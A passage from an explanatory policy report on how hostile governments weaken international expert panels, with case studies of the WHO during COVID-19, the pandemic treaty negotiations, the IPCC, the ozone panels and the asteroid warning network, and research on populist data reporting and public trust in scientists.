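Opponents will probably question the members' impartiality. Two weeks before his appointment, Haines co-wrote an article called *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, 2025). At the first meeting, before the panel had studied the question, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Japan Times). Nakamitsu said that the panel should communicate the true costs of deterrence, and of possessing nuclear weapons, in a non-political way.

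The panel has to judge a dispute over how much soot a nuclear war would produce, and members who want to abolish nuclear weapons have a reason to prefer the higher estimates. They can still assess the evidence accurately, and people who have spent their careers studying nuclear war usually have views about it. The members could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing their assumptions and considering the Los Alamos results in full.

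The Trump administration has been less hostile to this panel than to the one on AI. None of the drafts before the First Committee in 2025 concerned the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), so the United States didn't have to take a position on it. But it voted against a proposed group of experts on verifying disarmament, because of the cost. It added in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that disarmament had no shortage of working groups, and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious talks. Britain had given similar reasons for opposing the panel.

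## How did anti-globalist politics affect the World Health Organization and pandemic science?

The United States and Argentina left the WHO in early 2026. The organisation lost its largest donor and about a quarter of its staff. The remaining members have agreed on new pandemic rules that explicitly protect national sovereignty. However, the main treaty still isn't in force, mostly because rich and poor countries disagree about sharing viruses and vaccines.

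### What the WHO's experts depend on

When an outbreak looks dangerous, the WHO's director-general calls an emergency committee of outside experts, who advise on whether it is an international emergency and what governments should do. The director-general makes the decision and may issue recommendations, which governments don't have to follow. Other expert groups advise on vaccines and, twice a year, on which influenza strains the next flu vaccines should target.

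All of these experts rely on what governments send them. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports and rumours, but it can't send investigators without permission or punish a government that stays silent.

### The WHO's record in early 2020

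The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Two weeks later it repeated on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading this way. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to declare an emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, two days after its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had met Xi Jinping in Beijing and praised China's response. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of WHO officials complaining among themselves in early January that China was telling them too little.

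The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) complains that the WHO's leaders "echoed and praised China's response despite evidence of early underreporting", as quoted in WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*. The complaint is largely fair. Tedros may have thought praise was the only way to get investigators into China, which did admit an international team in February. But other governments had reason to believe what he said.

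Another American charge, that the WHO ignored a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019, is weaker. Jim O'Neill made it as US deputy health secretary, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. In its email, Taiwan asked for information and mentioned that patients in Wuhan were in isolation, which hinted at spread between people but didn't state it.

The WHO also made scientific mistakes. It once advised against wearing masks, and it claimed that COVID-19 wasn't airborne, a position it didn't officially reverse until 2024, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. The WHO concedes that nobody got everything right but stands by its response.

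An independent review led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared COVID-19 an international emergency about a week earlier. It also found that most governments wasted February 2020, the month after the declaration. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

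If the WHO deferred to China because it had no power to do otherwise, the obvious remedy is to give the WHO more power, which nationalists oppose. They can reply that the WHO would never use new powers against China, one of its leading members. The WHO's behaviour in January 2020 gives this argument some support.

### The search for the origins of COVID-19

In 2021 the WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts. An earlier mission, run jointly with China, had called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had said the idea needed more investigation.

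SAGO reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to the virus reaching people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided data that the WHO had requested:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients
- more detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets
- information about the research and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

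The members didn't all agree. One resigned, and three asked the WHO to take their names off the report.

China says it has shared information openly, but in 2021 it rejected a WHO plan that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. A month before SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of pathogens, reported, the Chinese vice-premier Liu Guozhong told the WHO's members that China would give an extra $500 million over five years. A government can therefore praise an international body and promise it money while withholding records its experts need. Withholding them did more damage to SAGO's work than American hostility, since no other government could supply them.

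SAGO's report also complicates the American accusation, made by Rubio and Kennedy in *Joint Statement*, that the WHO obstructed the sharing of critical information and concealed its failures. Whatever WHO leaders did in 2020, the organization's own experts later publicly listed what China had refused to hand over.

### The American and Argentine exits

Donald Trump first gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the WHO in July 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump ordered it again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the United States left a year later. In his order, Trump blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, also said the WHO had an agenda "driven by nations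 hostile to American interests".

Trump also objected to the cost. According to the order, quoted in Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026), China has three times the American population but contributes nearly 90% less. The comparison holds only if it includes voluntary contributions, which the United States chose to make. The WHO's membership dues are based mainly on national income, and China was already paying more than half as much in dues as the United States.

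The administration dismisses the danger of climate change but not that of pandemics, which it says it will prevent by working directly with other countries. This is less convincing because in August 2025 it cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus.

Argentina then left the WHO on 17 March 2026. Its president, Javier Milei, blamed the WHO for long COVID-19 lockdowns, though Argentina's previous government had imposed them. Health minister Mario Lugones celebrated the recovery of "health sovereignty", according to InfoSanPedro's *La OMS se dio por notificada de la salida de la Argentina*. He said Argentina would keep working with the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), particularly to obtain vaccines and medicines. PAHO also serves as the WHO's regional office, so Argentina has kept some of the practical benefits of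 membership. That arrangement may become less secure, because the United States has proposed ending its funding for PAHO (Samantaroy, 2026, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*).

Both exits raise legal problems. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. In May 2026 its members took note of Argentina's letter but removed the wording that would have recognised its departure. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations. It still owes its dues for 2024 and 2025, which the WHO puts at between $260 million and $280 million depending on exchange rates. The administration denies that it had to pay before leaving.

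### Money, staff and surveillance

The United States paid the WHO an average of about $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*. Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization* reports that together these made up around 18% of the WHO's funding.

The remaining members agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20%, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Even so, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and halved its management team. It lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, according to 林. Other countries were also reducing their contributions, so the American exit doesn't explain all the cuts.

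China hasn't filled the funding gap left by the US. It now pays more in dues than any other member, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Seventeen months after Liu promised $500 million, 林 found no record that China had paid any of it. China has nonetheless put forward a candidate to succeed Tedros.

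The withdrawal of US funding quickly threatened disease surveillance. In 2025 the WHO warned that a network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories might close. The United States had been the network's only funder and had paid about $8 million a year.

The United States has also lost data from other countries that could give early warning of a pandemic. The Independent reports that American officials hadn't settled how to replace it, though they say direct agreements with those countries will supply it. Lawrence Gostin, a health law expert at Georgetown University, doubts that more than a couple of dozen countries will sign, or that China will be among them. California joined the WHO's outbreak response network the day after the federal government left the organization.

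The effect on flu vaccines is smaller. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect flu samples, and a few reference centres analyse them. These centres have traditionally included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cancelled its advisory meeting on flu strains and then chose the same strains as the WHO. The United States can keep copying the WHO's published list. But leaving the WHO appeared to end its official role in choosing the strains, and American scientists may learn later than before about a strain that is starting to spread.

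### The dispute over the health regulations

WHO members amended the International Health Regulations by consensus in June 2024. The United States, then under Biden, had proposed its own changes two years earlier. The amendments create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and require each state to name an authority to oversee the regulations. They also add countering misinformation to the abilities states should develop.

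Rubio and Kennedy rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, just before the deadline. HHS claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That claim is wrong because the amended regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice.

Opponents did have some basis for their concern. Early in the negotiations, one proposal would have deleted "non-binding" from that definition, and another would have committed states to following WHO recommendations in an emergency. Negotiators dropped both before the final text. It is also reasonable to criticize the provision on misinformation. In 2020, someone who correctly said the virus was airborne would have been contradicting official advice, because the WHO claimed it wasn't.

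Rejecting the amendments doesn't fit the American complaint that the WHO was too slow to declare a pandemic, because the amendments gave such a declaration a legal meaning it lacked under the old regulations. Italy and Israel also rejected the changes, which took effect for most other countries in September 2025.

### The Pandemic Agreement and national sovereignty

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. The day before, Slovakia's government, which was sceptical of the agreement, had forced a committee vote that the United States did not attend. The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025).

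The treaty doesn't give the WHO power over national policy, though opponents claim it does. Nothing in its text gives the WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law, as quoted in PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Under the same clause, the WHO can't make states close their borders, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The treaty will bind only states that ratify it, and needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

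States that join will have to prepare pandemic plans, improve surveillance, strengthen their health workforce and report to a regular conference of the parties. They must also promote the transfer of technology to poorer countries, on terms that both sides accept. In a pandemic, manufacturers that sign contracts with the WHO would aim to offer it 20% of their output, at least half of that as a donation.

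Many of these duties are vague, which worries people with opposite politics. *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), published by the socialist website WSWS, criticizes the treaty as too weak. Nationalists worry that a national court will read the duties broadly, as Dutch judges did with climate policy. The sovereignty clause restrains only the WHO's secretariat, not national courts.

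The WHO's judgement could also have legal consequences. A pandemic emergency, as defined in WHO (2025), includes an event "at high risk" of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. The director-general decides when an event meets the definition, and that decision would trigger the manufacturers' duty to supply vaccines. This power goes beyond advice, but it is much less than control over national policy because companies would have accepted the duty by contract.

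Another objection is that pandemic spending diverts money from health programmes that would save more lives. David Bell, a public health physician, makes this argument in *UN Adopts ‘Pandemic Preparedness’ Declaration*, where he is quoted by the campaigning newsletter tdefender. The concern is serious for a poor country with a malaria problem. Whether he is right depends on how likely a severe pandemic is, and people easily underestimate the risk of rare disasters because most years pass without one.

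### Sharing viruses and vaccines

No state can sign the treaty until members finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products developed from them. Members missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. In November they were still negotiating and reaffirmed the aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

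Developing countries don't want to hand over samples and genetic data and then be the last to get vaccines. Indonesia refused to share bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason. Rich countries want researchers to be allowed to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. That would speed up research but make it very hard to know which companies owed anything in return.

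*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African states and the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, who can use them and when a company must start sharing the benefits. States also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

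Both sides in this dispute want an agreement, and the poorer states also appeal to sovereignty, in their case over their biological resources. Anti-globalist opposition therefore explains little of the delay.

Governments have done even less to create a standing scientific panel on pandemics. In 2020, experts convened by the biodiversity panel IPBES proposed an intergovernmental council on pandemic prevention. In 2021, the WHO and three other international agencies set up a One Health panel to advise them on diseases that spread between animals and people. Neither initiative has led to a pandemic equivalent of the IPCC. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a July draft, calls for better evidence on public health measures but treats the WHO as the coordinating authority.

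### What the opposition changed

The UN had planned to approve that declaration by consensus in September 2026, but objections from the United States and a few other countries forced a vote. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*. New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies" and to references to the unfinished annex. Because the declaration is non-binding, the opposition had little effect beyond preventing unanimous approval.

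Opposition probably had more influence on the binding texts. The sovereignty clause mentions lockdowns and vaccination, which looks like a direct response to the campaign against the treaty. It is harder to say who defeated the proposals for binding WHO recommendations, since many governments that were not hostile to the WHO also wanted to keep control of their own health policy.

Only two members have left the WHO, which recognises neither withdrawal. Losing American money has done the organisation far more harm than losing members. Even before the cuts, it could not make China share its data.

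## How do hostile governments weaken a panel, and what protects it?

A hostile government does the most harm to a scientific panel by withholding data that nobody else has, or by blocking decisions from the inside. A government that leaves takes money and experts with it, but the panel usually survives. Panels can limit the damage by using independent data, finding many donors and letting experts decide the wording of their own reports. These measures don't stop governments from becoming hostile. Hostility seems to depend more on how much a government would lose by acting on the findings.

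### Missing and inaccurate data

Political scientists have paid less attention to withheld data than to budget cuts, hostile speeches and threats to withdraw. *Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, *World Politics*, 2024) examines whether populist governments send less scientific data to international organisations than other governments do, and whether the data they send is less accurate.

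The classification of leaders as populists comes from a dataset by three economists, who went through 770 books, chapters and articles on populism and classified 1,482 leaders since 1900. Leaders count as populists if they divide society into "the people" and "the elites" and claim to be the only true representative of the people. Fifty-one presidents and prime ministers meet this test.

Carnegie and her colleagues measured missing data in the World Bank's main collection of development statistics. They picked 252 indicators on energy, the environment and public health, such as hospital beds per thousand people, and calculated the share missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. Many populists govern richer countries with better statistics, so a simple comparison shows less missing data under populists (54%) than under other leaders (59%). The researchers therefore compared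 each country with itself over time, and allowed for its income, its level of democracy, whether its leader was right-wing and any loan programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

When a populist took office, missing data rose by about 7% of a standard deviation, meaning three or four more of the 252 indicators were missing. That is a small change for a collection where more than half the entries are blank anyway, but it is about as large as the estimated effect of a seven-point fall on a 21-point scale of democracy.

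The researchers then separated the indicators that governments supply directly, just under half of the total, from those that other organisations estimate or fill in. The gap appeared clearly in the figures from governments and much less reliably in the others. It didn't appear in non-scientific statistics, most of which are economic. These results suggest that populist governments are responsible for the gap, and that it has something to do with science.

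To test accuracy, they looked at greenhouse gas emissions, which developed countries must report every year under the UN climate convention. They compared these reports with independent estimates by the European Commission and a Dutch environmental agency. The difference between the two was about 25% larger under populists, so a difference of 4% would become 5%. *Populists are Attacking Science to Undermine Global Governance* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024), an article for general readers, describes this as "a 25 percent gap", which makes it sound much worse than it is.

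Some errors overstated emissions and others understated them, so populists weren't consistently hiding emissions. Independent experts also check these reports, which makes lying difficult. The researchers think the errors more likely occurred because governments had cut budgets and dismissed staff, and the remaining staff did the job less well.

### How far to trust the result

The same troubles that bring a populist to power might also leave the statistics office short of resources, and a study of past records can't fully rule this out. But the result held up each time the researchers checked it, whether they allowed for economic crises, unemployment and nationalism, used another list of populists, or left out the United States. They also found that reporting tends to recover within three years of a populist's departure, though their direct comparison of the years before and after a departure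 rests on only 33 observations and isn't statistically significant.

The researchers expected populists to withhold data and to send inaccurate data as parts of the same strategy, but governments that did more of one didn't consistently do more of the other. The researchers conclude that populists don't choose between the two methods. The result could also mean that withheld data and inaccurate data have separate causes.

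Much of the missing data also appears later. The World Bank's first edition after a given year lacks 97% of that year's figures. The share missing is 47% two years after that year and about 30% after four. The Bank's records fill in faster for years under populists than for other years, so the study probably understates how much data is missing at the time. Such delays are tolerable for a climate panel that reports every seven years but not for a committee trying to contain an outbreak.

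The study doesn't cover how much any of this affects scientific panels. Three or four missing statistics from one country would hardly change an IPCC estimate, but a smaller inquiry is more vulnerable. China hindered the WHO's expert group on the origins of COVID-19 by withholding genetic sequences from early patients. *Perils of Populism*, the draft of a later book by Carnegie and Clark (2023), lists 22 countries that had populist leaders between 1990 and 2017. The list includes India but not China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, which have all obstructed a panel or its experts. Panels therefore have at least as much reason to worry about secretive governments as about populist ones.

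### Cooperation behind closed doors

Some governments denounce an international organisation in public and work with it in private. *Private Participation* (Carnegie, Clark and Kaya, 2024) found this at the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble. Directors representing member countries submit confidential statements to its board, and the IMF declassifies them after several years.

*How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, in The Journal of Politics, summarises an analysis of about 55,000 of these statements from 1987 to 2017. Populist-led countries submitted about 80% more than other countries, after allowing for other differences, and their tone was just as positive. The same countries were less likely to take part in the IMF's loan programmes, which voters can see. A populist who campaigned against global bankers has good reason to hide cooperation with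 the IMF from voters.

American officials commented on drafts of the second edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to sign it. The United States has gone further with the IPCC and stopped attending its sessions altogether. A hostile government gives up much less by staying away from the IPCC than from the IMF, because the IMF offers its members money and advice, while anyone can read an IPCC report for free.

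### Less qualified delegates

In 2019 Donald Trump nominated Kelly Craft as American ambassador to the UN. She had briefly been ambassador to Canada and had said she believed in "both sides of the science" on climate change. In the working paper *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) asked whether populists often make such appointments.

One study gathered the backgrounds of more than 1,600 senior officials posted to the UN system between 1950 and 2022, and analysed the ambassadors by education and previous years as a UN diplomat. It argues that a poor country needs a skilled ambassador to get anything out of the UN, whereas a powerful country will get a hearing whoever it sends.

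The results mostly agree with this. In countries with large economies, populists were 27 percentage points less likely than other leaders to appoint someone with an elite education, and their ambassadors had about a year and a half less experience at the UN. The researchers found no such pattern in countries with small economies.

"Elite education" here means a highest degree from one of 11 American and British universities, so a career diplomat from the best university in Delhi or Paris counts as less qualified than a party donor who went to Yale. Years of experience is a better measure. Few large economies have had populist leaders, so a handful of governments probably account for much of the result. The researchers also didn't test whether the UN worked worse with less qualified ambassadors.

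It is unclear whether a poor delegate would do a panel much harm. An independent panel has no government delegates. In an intergovernmental panel, a loyalist who doesn't know the procedures might cause less trouble than an experienced obstructer. The country that sent the loyalist would then be harmed most.

### Who leaves, and what happens next

Populism is a poor predictor of which countries leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The annual number hasn't risen in recent years, even though there are far more organisations to leave. A country is more likely to leave when its policy preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less bargaining strength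 later.

One study found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, because many populist and nationalist governments never leave an international organisation. Other researchers have found that nationalism does matter, so the question isn't settled. The study also found that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement powers. This counts against the sovereignty objection, because if the loss of self-government drove withdrawals, those organisations should lose members first.

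Most threats to leave are bargaining tactics. By some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The country stayed after getting lower costs for American senders. About half the countries that do leave come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence in its absence. In 2025 it announced a third departure.

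Organisations usually survive withdrawals, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argued in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). The risk is greater when a founding member leaves, and a powerful country's exit can encourage others to follow. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. But the remaining members may also find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the Pandemic Agreement might not have been possible with the United States in the negotiations.

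These findings may not fully apply to panels, because the data covers treaty-based organisations such as the WHO, and neither the IPCC nor the UN's AI panel is based on a treaty. The data also ends before the American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026. The IPCC is short of money partly because its largest donor left, and it could survive as an organisation but still be unable to fund its next report.

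### Six ways to weaken a panel

The studies and the cases described earlier suggest six channels through which a government can weaken a panel:

| Channel | Example | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld data | China and the early COVID-19 sequences | The evidence, if nobody else has the data |
| Pressure on a state's own scientists | Brazil's purge of experts who tracked deforestation | The evidence, sometimes permanently |
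| Blocked wording | Disputes over "fossil fuels" in IPCC working documents | The summary and the timetable |
| Lost money | The end of American payments to the IPCC | Speed and staff, and evidence if the money paid for measurements |
| Weak delegates | Loyalists as UN ambassadors | Mostly the state's own influence |
| Exit | The American departure from the IPCC | Attendance, and often money |

Pressure on scientists may do the most lasting harm, because it affects research before any panel sees it. A later government can release a report that its predecessor withheld, but it can't recover data, such as air samples, that nobody collected. Jair Bolsonaro removed scientists who were cataloguing deforestation in the Amazon. Carnegie and colleagues recount that Mexico's left-wing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, cut funding to scientific institutes as part of a campaign against what he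 called a "golden bureaucracy".

Delaying a report is worse than blocking wording in its summary. If delegates delete a finding from an IPCC summary, the deletion matters because ministers mostly read the summary, but the finding is still in the chapters, where a determined reader can look it up. Delay can hold up the chapters as well.

The effect of a funding cut depends on what the money paid for. A panel can still reach the same conclusions with fewer meetings, but the WHO's measles laboratories can't detect outbreaks if they close.

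Hostile governments do the least damage to a panel's findings when they send weak delegates or withdraw. A government's absence from a plenary changes the report only if that government would have supplied something nobody else could.

### How organisations respond

In their 2026 book *Global Governance Under Fire*, Allison Carnegie and Richard Clark describe how organisations defend themselves. According to the Kellogg Institute's *Ricky Clark Book launch*, there are four defences: sidelining a hostile leader, appeasing the leader, sidelining the leader's voters, and appeasing those voters.

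An organisation sidelines a leader by getting money or information from somebody else. Carnegie and Clark (2020) argued in *Security Through Solidarity* that organisations short of information get it from one another, even though it may be sensitive and their members may object. An organisation appeases a leader by offering better terms, such as a loan with fewer conditions. It can sideline voters by hiding its dealings with their government, so that the leader doesn't lose support at home. It can also appease voters by speaking to them directly, sometimes in the populists' own language. In a review of the book, Louis (2026), in *Le populisme à l'assaut de la gouvernance mondiale*, gives the example of organisations that present themselves as the last resort of the poorest.

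All four have drawbacks. Clark says that sidelining a hostile government makes an organisation less democratic, because such organisations exist so that governments with different views can work together. In the draft, he and Carnegie warn that "secrecy and bribery" make organisations less legitimate and less transparent. If a secret deal is discovered, it also gives evidence to populists who claim that foreign officials make deals behind the people's backs.

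Most of the evidence on how international bodies defend themselves against hostile governments comes from financial institutions, and some of their defences would suit a scientific panel badly. A panel has no loans to offer, so the obvious way to appease a government is to soften a finding, which defeats the panel's purpose. Secret cooperation is nearly as bad for a body that asks people to trust its published reasoning. Sidelining the hostile government, by working around it, suits a panel better. When the US government stopped nominating IPCC authors, American universities nominated them instead, and the panel kept much of its American expertise without changing its reports.

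Louis thinks the book treats very different organisations as alike. She also wishes it had examined how populist attacks differ from authoritarian ones. This gap matters for panels because several of the governments that have obstructed them most effectively are authoritarian and don't need to impress voters.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's simpler advice is for organisations to hold regular reviews in which all members can raise complaints, instead of dealing with each angry government separately, and to make it easy for members that leave to return. The IPCC already makes returning easy.

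### Design choices

Membership in a personal capacity protects a panel against two of the six channels. Delegates can't block the text if the experts settle it themselves, and a government that leaves can't recall experts who don't represent it. The UN's AI panel kept both of its American members after the United States voted against their appointment. The protection is weaker for scientists who work for the state. A NASA researcher may need her employer's permission to take part, even if the panel appoints her in a personal capacity.

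A panel with many donors is safer than one with a few, as the measles network showed when its only funder pulled out, but many donors are hard to find. Even compulsory dues can go unpaid, as when the United States left the WHO without paying its last two years of dues. Private foundations can help, though each raises questions about its motives. A panel might do better to cap the share any one donor may give and to build up reserves, so that it has time to adjust when a government stops paying.

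Carnegie and colleagues recommend that organisations gather more of their own information from a wider range of sources. The best example comes from the ozone treaty. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. The following year, researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell.

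Satellites provide a similar check on deforestation and some emissions, but they can't provide an early patient's records or a test result from inside an AI company. Governments also usually own the satellites, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending two NASA missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit. Even independent estimates may depend on official figures. The European emissions database that Carnegie and her colleagues used relies partly on agencies that get their data from governments.

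Published procedures and review comments, such as the IPCC's, help a panel answer the charge that it has manipulated a text. Publicity also makes it harder for a government to obstruct in private while claiming to support the science, which may be why the IPCC's members argued over naming countries in their minutes. But clear rules don't prevent delay, because a government can use every opportunity they give it to object, especially where decisions need consensus. Voting would protect the timetable better, but outvoted governments would find the reports easier to reject.

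The AI panel makes no policy recommendations, in the hope of avoiding political fights. This seems to offer only weak protection. The IPCC has followed a similar rule for decades, and politicians have attacked it anyway, because a finding about coal has obvious consequences for coal mines.

### The ozone panels and the asteroid network

Two international expert bodies have met little hostility, although both deal with worldwide dangers and both give advice.

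The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals has three assessment panels. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another covers the effects of its loss, and the third, the technology panel, covers the substitutes for banned chemicals and what they cost. The experts write their assessments at least every four years, and governments do not approve the text line by line. The technology panel includes people from industry who know whether a substitute works.

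The second is the International Asteroid Warning Network, which grew out of discussions in a UN committee on outer space. Observatories and institutes join by signing a statement of intent, and they share what their telescopes find. The network issues a warning when an object more than ten metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. It did so in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to about 3% the next month, then dropped almost to zero within a week as astronomers refined the orbit.

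| | Ozone panels | Asteroid network | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text | Experts | Participating institutions | Experts write it; governments approve the summaries |
| Makes recommendations | Yes, including on exemptions | Yes, above published thresholds | No |
| Cost of acting | Low for most chemicals | Low so far | High for fossil fuel producers |
| Political opposition | Limited | Very little | Persistent |

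The design of both bodies explains some of this. Experts control the text, and astronomers in different countries can calculate an asteroid's path from the same public observations, so no government can easily fake or suppress a warning.

But design doesn't seem to be the main reason, because nationalists would then dislike the ozone panels more than the IPCC. The panels' assessments can lead to controls that bind even the governments that voted against them, which nothing the IPCC publishes can do. Yet the Trump administration left the ozone treaty off its January 2026 list of 66 bodies to abandon. The list included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, so the administration hadn't simply overlooked small technical organisations.

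The asteroid network also fails one of the design tests, because NASA pays for a large part of the world's asteroid searches and an American withdrawal would severely damage the network. It has been safe so far because no American government has wanted to withdraw.

Cost explains more. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damage ozone and could sell substitutes, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Watching for asteroids threatens no industry. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, for a few hundred million dollars, far less than it would cost to replace the world's power stations.

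The ozone treaty also offers a rough test, because its rules stayed the same while the cost of obeying them varied. Methyl bromide, a gas farmers used against soil pests, was harder to replace than the chemicals in refrigerators. Developed countries had agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The United States, under pressure from strawberry and tomato growers, asked to use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. An expert committee judged the requests, and governments fought over them at a special meeting in 2004. The treaty's design didn't prevent a dispute once a politically important group stood to lose money.

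The reverse happened with hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of the older chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut their use under the ozone treaty, and in 2022 the US Senate approved the change by 69 votes to 27. Many Republicans voted for it even though it was a climate measure. American manufacturers supported it because they had the next generation of substitutes ready to sell.

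Ozone science had political opponents. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to repeal the American ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. The bill failed, partly because industry had already invested in alternatives.

Design and cost are partly linked, since the technology panel helped governments find out which substitutes were affordable. A climate or AI panel could do more of this by including engineers who can estimate the cost of safer alternatives, though this wouldn't help where no cheap alternative exists.

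The asteroid network hasn't yet faced a hard case. Pushing an asteroid off course moves the point where it would land, so a push that is too weak might make it hit a country that wasn't originally in danger. A government facing that risk might quickly object to the network's calculations and to its right to make them.

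## Do attacks on expert panels change what the public thinks of them?

Politicians who attack an international body can lower public confidence in it, but the measured effects are small and occur mostly among people who already side with the attacker. Much of the evidence concerns the UN as a whole or scientists in general, because researchers have seldom studied opinions of specific scientific panels.

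Voters, like governments, can reject a panel without disputing its findings or opposing all action on the risk. A farmer might think the IPCC is a club for foreign bureaucrats but still believe that droughts are getting worse, and want his government to build reservoirs but not to tax diesel. He would count as an opponent in a poll about the IPCC but as a supporter of action in one about reservoirs. Pollsters therefore need to ask separately about trust in a panel, belief in its findings and support for action.

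### Trust in scientists before the American withdrawals

For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country had a low average. 78% of people considered scientists qualified, but 57% thought most of them were honest and only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

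In 41 of the countries surveyed, there was no clear link between trust in scientists and a person's place on the left–right scale. People on the right generally trusted scientists less in several countries in Europe and North America, but more in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. In the United States, the result depended on which political labels were used. Americans who called themselves conservative trusted scientists less than liberals did, but those who placed themselves on the right trusted them about as much as those on the left.

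Cologna and her colleagues suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain this better than ideology does, since the right has encouraged suspicion of scientists in some countries and the left may have done so in others. If so, attacks by politicians can create distrust. But a single survey can't show whether leaders persuaded their followers or adopted a view their followers already held.

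Most people also wanted scientists to have a say in policy, and only 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking. People on the right were less keen on this, even though they trusted scientists very slightly more than people on the left did across all the countries combined, after adjusting for other differences. So some people apparently respect scientists' work but don't want them advising ministers, which is close to the sovereignty objection.

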